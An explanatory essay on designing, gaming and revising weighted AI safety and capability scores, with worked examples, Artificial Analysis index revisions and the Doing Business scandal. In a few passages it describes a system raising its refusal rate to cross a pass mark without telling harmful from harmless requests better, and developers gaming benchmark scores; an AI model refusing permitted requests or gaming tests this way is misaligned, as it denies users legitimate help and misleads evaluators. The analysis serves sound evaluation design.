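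Hiding the weights protects the score less than it seems to, because anyone who has the metric values and totals of enough systems can calculate the weights. In the running example, the results of Systems A and B give two equations, and the fact that the weights add up to 1 gives a third. The only solution is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weights stay secret only if the evaluator also withholds the separate metrics or the totals, and buyers need the metrics most.

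A developer often doesn't need the exact weights to game a score. U.S. News doesn't reveal how much each range of class sizes counts, perhaps to discourage gaming, as Thaddeus suggests, but every university knows that smaller classes score better.

Changing the weights at random has no effect on a developer who wants the highest average score, because

E[S] = Σ E[wᵢ] xᵢ

where E means the average over the possible weights. The developer can treat the average weights as if they were fixed. A pass mark is different. Suppose the evaluator uses either the chat assistant's weights or the email agent's, with equal probability. System A would score 0.825 or 0.665 and pass half the time. To be sure of passing, it would have to raise its resistance to planted instructions from 0.40 to 0.67.

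The evaluator could get the same protection without secrecy by publishing both sets of weights and requiring a pass under each. This is usually better, because if the weights are secret, outsiders can't check the score or find out whether the evaluator adjusted the weights after seeing the results. An evaluator with a strong reason for secrecy could at least deposit the weights with an auditor before testing and publish them afterwards. Keeping test items private is easier to justify than keeping weights private, since outsiders can still check the formula and an auditor can check the items on their behalf.

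### Audits and paired metrics

The most direct way to counter false or selective reports is to audit them. Thaddeus found most of the discrepancies using only Columbia's public course directory and its government filings. Similarly, an auditor of an AI system would test a declared filter instead of giving credit for its existence.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard counter repeated attempts by publishing every result permanently and limiting private testing, for example to three versions at a time. Publishing all results works well because luck averages out. If the evaluator averaged B's five attempts, B's chance of reaching 0.81 would be 14% instead of 87%.

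Pairing a metric with its opposite penalizes easy ways of raising the score. Artificial Analysis pairs refusal with harmless requests for this reason, and the pair also limits what a model can gain from being more cautious throughout a test. But the penalty has to be large enough. At the running example's exchange rate, making a system stricter raises its score as long as it loses less than 1.67 points on harmless requests for each point it gains on refusal. System B could raise refusal from 0.80 to 0.825, let its answering of harmless requests fall from 0.75 to 0.725, and pass with exactly 0.80 without getting any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

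This would be a fair trade for the chat assistant, because its weights come from expected harm and B's expected harm would fall by 500 units a month. The same change could easily make things worse in a hospital, where many alarming questions are legitimate.

Evaluators can also choose metrics that don't automatically rise with capability. Ren and colleagues give the Brier score as an example of a metric that does. People use it to measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but it adds the squared calibration error to a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Across language models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for calibration error alone. A developer who wants to improve on calibration error therefore has to work on calibration.

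### When steering developers is the purpose

Many evaluators publish weights because they want developers to respond to them. Ren and colleagues describe benchmarks as an implicit competition that directs research effort and money. If an index gives resistance to planted instructions a weight of 0.5 and developers then work on that resistance, the index has had its intended effect. Secret weights would make this harder, since developers couldn't tell which improvement the evaluator wanted most.

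A published score steers developers well when its metrics are hard to raise without the behaviour they are meant to measure and when work on them doesn't displace more valuable work. If an important hazard has no good test, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula suggests that less should depend on the score. For instance, the score could inform a purchase instead of deciding it automatically. They also found that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with stronger incentives for the first. A developer could likewise make one team responsible for the published metrics and another for the hazards that no test covers, and keep the second team's pay independent of the score.

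## How can weights and pass marks be revised without breaking comparison over time?

An organisation can revise a composite score and still compare results over time if it keeps its old data, recalculates past scores with the new formula and publishes both versions for a while. Otherwise, it must either keep a formula that gradually stops reflecting current risks or publish new scores that cannot be compared with the old ones.

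Suppose the owner of the email agent changes the weights from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, which fit the expected harm in that deployment. Over the same year, System A's resistance to planted instructions rises from 0.40 to 0.60, and nothing else about the system changes.

| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights in both years | 0.825 | 0.865 | +0.040 |
| New weights in both years | 0.665 | 0.765 | +0.100 |
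| Scores as published | 0.825 | 0.765 | −0.060 |

System A improved under either formula, but its published score fell. Similarly, the blog datamager points out that the top score on Artificial Analysis's index of model capability fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 by mid-2026, while the best models got much better.

### Triggers set in advance

An evaluator who decides case by case when to revise can wait until a favoured system starts to lose. Publishing the triggers for revision beforehand removes most of that freedom. The thresholds in this table are only illustrations.

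| Trigger | Possible rule | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A metric saturates | More than 80% of systems score above 0.95 | Add a harder test and turn the old one into a gate |
| Effective weights leave a stated band | Refusal explains under 20% or over 70% of the variation in the score | Find out why before changing any weight |
| A judge changes | Any new version of the judge or scoring program | Re-score stored responses |
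| An incident shows a hazard that no metric covers | One serious case in real use | Add a gate now and a metric at the next revision |
| Harm estimates change | The frequency or damage of a hazard doubles | Recalculate the weights and the pass mark |

The second trigger should only start a review. The evaluator should calculate the effective weights on a fixed panel of systems so that no vendor can set off the trigger by entering a few weak systems.

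A saturated safety test is worth keeping as a gate because a later system might still fail it badly. Artificial Analysis dropped WildGuardTest, which tests whether models recognise harmful prompts and replies, from its Decision Index. None of the six tests in the new version covered harmful content, so a model that got much worse at recognising it would lose no points. Artificial Analysis (2026) handled another saturated test better in June. It removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, from its Intelligence Index but kept running it on new models and publishing the results.

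A new metric for a newly discovered hazard has to take its weight from the others. If it gets weight u and the rest shrink in proportion, the new score is

S′ = (1 − u)S + u × x_new

If an email agent deletes a customer's files without permission, the evaluator might add a test for this with a weight of 0.2. System B scored 0.815 under the email agent's weights. If it scores 0.60 on the new test, its total falls to 0.772, below the pass mark of 0.80.

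### Version numbers and re-scoring

Every published score needs a version number that identifies the weights, pass mark, tests and judge behind it. How much of the history an evaluator can then restore depends on what changed:

- If only the weights changed, the evaluator can recalculate every old total from the stored metric values in seconds.
- If the judge changed, the evaluator needs the stored responses and has to run the new judge on all of them.
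- If the tests changed, the evaluator has to run the old systems again, which is impossible once a developer has withdrawn them.

The first case is the easiest, and *ReproScore* (Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prepare for it. *ReproScore* rates research software on how well its developers have prepared it for other people to run. The weights are in a small text file, separate from the scoring code, with a name and a version number. A program checks that the weights add up to 1 and can recalculate scores from stored records without downloading the software again.

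The default file gives 0.30 to the description of the computing environment, 0.25 to access to data, 0.20 to documentation, 0.15 to portability and 0.10 to other signs of reproducibility. An example file for bioinformatics, "bioinformatics-v1", changes these weights to 0.35, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10. Software that scores 80, 40, 70, 90 and 60 on the five criteria would get 67.5 with the default file and 61.5 with the bioinformatics file, before any penalties. Anyone can trace the six-point difference to the stated priority on data, and two archives can compare scores if both used the same version of the same file.

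Good version control doesn't make a score accurate. Samuel and colleagues tested their score on 423 software projects, and it was barely better than guessing at separating projects that ran from those that failed (c-statistic 0.536). They intend the score to show what kind of problem a project has, and its parts do that much better.

Artificial Analysis (2026) dealt with the second case in August, when it replaced the judges for three of the tests in its Intelligence Index and updated a fourth test. It then restated all its published results. Most models moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, enough to change the order near the top of the table.

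The third case is the hardest because many models may have no score under the new version. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka copies Artificial Analysis's index into a gallery of language models. On 2 November 2026, six days after version 5 came out, 87 of the models in the gallery had a page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a total under the new version. Raschka keeps the old and new scores in separate fields, lets readers sort by either, and marks missing scores as missing instead of substituting old ones. Buyers who keep their own records of safety scores could do the same.

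### Overlap periods and linking

Statisticians who compile price indices have the same problem whenever they replace the basket of goods. They price both baskets in the same period, then multiply the new series by the ratio of the old basket's price to the new one's, so that the new series continues from the old. An index linked this way at every revision is called a chained index.

An evaluator could do the same with anchor systems, which are fixed copies of a few systems scored under both formulas during an overlap period. Open-weight models make good anchors because the evaluator can keep a copy that no developer can change or withdraw. The link factor is

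L = S_old / S_new

The factor that converts a new score to the old scale differs between the two systems. It is 0.825 / 0.665, or about 1.24, for System A and 0.795 / 0.815, or about 0.98, for System B. Applying A's factor to B's new score would give 1.01, which is above the maximum. Dividing the average old score by the average new score gives a shared factor of 1.09, which would convert A's new score to 0.73 and B's to 0.89, although their actual old scores were 0.825 and 0.795.

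A more flexible conversion doesn't help. A straight line does pass through both systems:

S_old = 0.958 − 0.2 × S_new

But it slopes downwards, so a higher score under the new formula would convert to a lower score under the old one. If a revision reverses the order of two systems, no conversion that preserves the order of scores can reproduce both of their old scores.

Price indices mostly avoid this difficulty because their users want the average change in prices, not the position of each shop. Linking can also work for safety scores when it tracks the average of a stable group of systems, or successive versions of one product whose strengths and weaknesses stay the same. For example, a system that scored exactly 80% of A's value on every metric would have the same link factor as A, 1.24.

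The evaluator should therefore choose anchors with different strengths and publish the factor for each. If the factors differ by no more than measurement noise, one factor can join the series. If they range from 0.98 to 1.24, it is more honest to show a break in the chart and restate the scores of every system the evaluator can still score.

### Fixed limits and common scales

Some breaks come from normalisation, and designers can prevent these by fixing the limits of the scale. The Italian statisticians Matteo Mazziotta and Adriano Pareto designed an index for this purpose, the adjusted Mazziotta–Pareto index. It converts each metric to

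r = 70 + 60 × (X − Min) / (Max − Min)

The designer sets Min and Max so that the distance between them equals the metric's full range over all the years compared, and their midpoint is a reference value, such as the first year's average. The reference value always gets 100. The index then takes the mean M of a unit's values and subtracts s²/M, where s is their standard deviation, as a penalty for uneven results. Values of 120 and 80 give a score of 96 instead of their mean, 100.

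If refusal rates run from 70% to 100% and the reference is 85%, a system that refuses 95% gets 120. If a system that refuses only 45% joins later, it gets 20 and the older system stays at 120. Under ordinary min-max scaling, the older system's score would change. If the designer recalculated the limits to include the new system, they would have to restate all the old scores.

The Human Development Index has used fixed limits since 2014, such as 20 and 85 years for life expectancy and $100 and $75,000 for income per person. Scores can still saturate under fixed limits, because a country above $75,000 gets full marks for income however rich it becomes. The United Nations also recalculates earlier years with current data and methods, and advises readers to use the recalculated figures instead of comparing figures from old reports.

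AI evaluators need fixed limits most for metrics that depend on the other models being compared. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis compares models in pairs and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess. A model's rating can change as new models join. According to Raschka, the index converts the rating to (Elo − 500) / 2000, and Artificial Analysis freezes the rating used in the total. A model frozen at 1,812 therefore contributes 0.656, even if its published rating later changes.

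Item response theory can put models on a common scale by estimating the difficulty of each test separately from the ability of each model, so adding a hard test doesn't lower every model's score. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one such scale. Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index with version 5 of its main index to track capability on one continuous scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models from 2024 to 2026 and puts the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier.

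datamager replayed four versions of the Artificial Analysis index on a scale of this kind and kept the scores of old models frozen. New tests then changed the old scores by exactly zero, but only because the method forbids it. If an early estimate was wrong, it stays wrong. Safety scores have a further difficulty, since a single trait describes safety benchmarks poorly. An evaluator would probably need separate scales for refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

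### Two indices revised in 2026

Artificial Analysis has revised its Intelligence Index several times in a year and kept unusually full records of the changes. The index measures capability, not safety, but it is a weighted average like the scores described here. Version 4.0, released in January, dropped three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing, VentureBeat reported. The top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.3 with version 5.

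| Test | Subject | Weight in 4.3 | Weight in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business workflows | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 10% | 5% |
| GDPval-AA | Tasks from many occupations | 10% | removed |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a command line | 10% | 10% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 10% | removed |
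| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | – | 15% |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 10% | 10% (harder questions) |
| AA-Omniscience | Knowledge and avoiding false answers | 15% | 15% (revised questions) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 10% | 10% (refined version) |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 5% | removed |
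| **Share on private tests** | | **45%** | **60%** |

Only the four tests that kept their names and gained no new questions provide continuity, and they carry 35% of the weight in the new index. Tests with changed questions carry another 35%, and new tests carry 30%.

Results for the same models under both versions show that a single link factor wouldn't work here either. Users can choose how much effort these models put into a task. Between the lowest and highest effort settings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 points in version 4.3 and 29 in version 5, while GPT-6.1 Sol gained 10 points in version 4.3 and 20 in version 5. One version 5 point therefore corresponds to about 0.69 version 4.3 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.50 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

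The gap between the best proprietary model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The leading models may differ between the two comparisons, so the change could come from the new tests, the new models or both. Scoring both pairs of leaders under both versions would show which.

Artificial Analysis (2026) removed several tests and questions because of saturation. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, in September. In version 5, it then removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience and cut 30 of CritPt's 70 questions because seven leading models had solved them in every attempt. A model that solved 49 of the 70, including all 30 easy ones, goes from 70% to 47.5%. Removing easy questions restores the spread between models' scores, but it slightly favours new models, which no longer lose points if they fail one.

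The share of private tests has risen from about 20% in June to 60% in October, to make gaming harder. Outsiders can now check less of the total, so the published weights and separate results matter more.

Artificial Analysis changed its Decision Index even more thoroughly in November.

| Test | Weight in version 1 | Weight in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience-Decision | 25% | 15% |
| HLE-MultiChoice | 25% | 15% |
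| When2Call | 25% | 10% |
| WildGuardTest | at most 25% | removed |
| AA-Paperclip | – | 30% |
| AA-Symmetry | – | 15% |
| EvalSafe-O\*NET-AA | – | 15% |
| **Share on private tests** | **25%** | **45%** |

The unit of measurement changed as well. Most of the tests now use a score that rewards justified confidence:

score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

Here p is the probability that a model gives its chosen answer, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is 90% sure gets 99.5 points for a right answer and 9.5 for a wrong one. This reversed the order at the top of the table for specialised decision models. GLiDE v1.2 leads Drex Max v1.1 by 60 to 58 on the accuracy metrics, but Drex Max is narrowly ahead on the new score. The evaluator could isolate this effect by also publishing scores that use the new weights with the old unit. Artificial Analysis has since moved to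 version 2.1, which has the same six weights but a revised AA-Symmetry, so a score labelled only "version 2" would be ambiguous.

### Moving the pass mark

A pass mark needs its own revision whenever the weights change. Linking can't supply the new pass mark, because the result depends on which system's link factor is used. Dividing 0.80 by System A's factor gives a pass mark of 0.645, which both systems would meet with the email agent's weights. Dividing 0.80 by System B's factor gives 0.82, which neither would meet.

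Some examiners pass the same share of candidates each time. That would be a poor rule for safety, where the pass mark should be based on how much harm the organisation will tolerate.

The public chat assistant had a maximum possible harm of 100,000 units a month, so a pass mark of 0.80 allowed up to 20,000. If planted instructions double from 100 to 200 a month, the maximum rises to 120,000 and the weights become 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33. System B's score rises from 0.795 to 0.804, so B would pass at 0.80 even though its expected harm has risen from 20,500 to 23,500 units. To keep the limit at 20,000, the organisation has to raise the pass mark to 0.833, at which B still fails.

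### Doing Business

The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports show how revision can ruin an index. They ranked about 190 economies by how easy their regulations made running a company, using a simple average of scores on ten topics. The Bank changed the method several times, and over about a decade Chile's rank moved between 25th and 57th. It tended to fall under President Michelle Bachelet, a socialist, and rise under Sebastián Piñera, a conservative.

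In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, told *The Wall Street Journal* that changes in method had caused much of this movement. He apologised to Chile and suggested that politics might have been involved, but said within days that he had seen no sign of manipulation. An outside audit found none either. Researchers at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, recalculated the ranking with a constant method, and most of Chile's swings disappeared. If the Bank had published a constant-method series beside every new ranking, readers could have seen that most of the swings came from changes in method.

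The later irregularities were worse. The Bank suspended the reports in August 2020, and its review concluded that China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition instead of 78th. In September 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate, reported that staff had altered China's data under pressure from the Bank's leaders, who were then seeking support for more capital. The firm said staff had first considered changing the method, such as by counting Hong Kong's results with China's. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017, disputed the findings about her role. The Bank ended *Doing Business* the same month the firm reported.

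A versioned formula would have exposed the problem with Chile's rank but not the one with China's, because in China's case staff altered the inputs. To guard against altered inputs, an evaluator needs a permanent log of every data change, with a name and a reason for each, and an outsider who can recalculate the results from the original records.

### Schedules, triggers and who decides

Scheduled revision is predictable, and nobody can time it to help a particular system. But if a metric fails at a random point in a yearly cycle, the evaluator waits an average of six months to repair it. Triggered revision is faster, but frequent changes make the score hard to follow. Artificial Analysis released at least six versions of its Intelligence Index, including minor updates, in the 19 weeks from mid-June to late October 2026. It had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model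 launches, then released some early because models were improving so fast.

Forecasting which tests will need replacing at the next scheduled date can reduce the conflict. datamager proposes replacing any test that models are likely to saturate within six months, and expected SciCode to last beyond 2028. But Artificial Analysis removed SciCode in October 2026, so evaluators also retire tests for reasons that a saturation forecast can't predict.

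A safety score probably works best if its weights and tests are revised yearly and triggered changes between revisions are limited to gates and faulty judges. A new gate can take effect immediately after an incident without altering anyone's composite score, so it protects users and keeps scores comparable over time. Correcting a judge does change the composite scores, so the evaluator has to restate them on the same day.

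The organisation that bears the harm, or a regulator, should approve the estimates behind the new weights, as with the first set. The evaluator's technical staff can check the triggers and calculate the weights, and developers can comment on a draft but shouldn't have a vote. Everyone should settle the formula before anyone calculates the new ranking. The evaluator can then publish the old and new rankings together, with a list of every system whose verdict changes.

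The deployment's owner still has to decide what to do about systems that passed under the old version. A system that fails a new gate for a serious hazard should immediately stop handling the affected tasks. If a system falls only slightly short of the new pass mark, the owner can give its developer a fixed period to improve it. The owner should announce how long that period will be before anyone knows which systems will need it.
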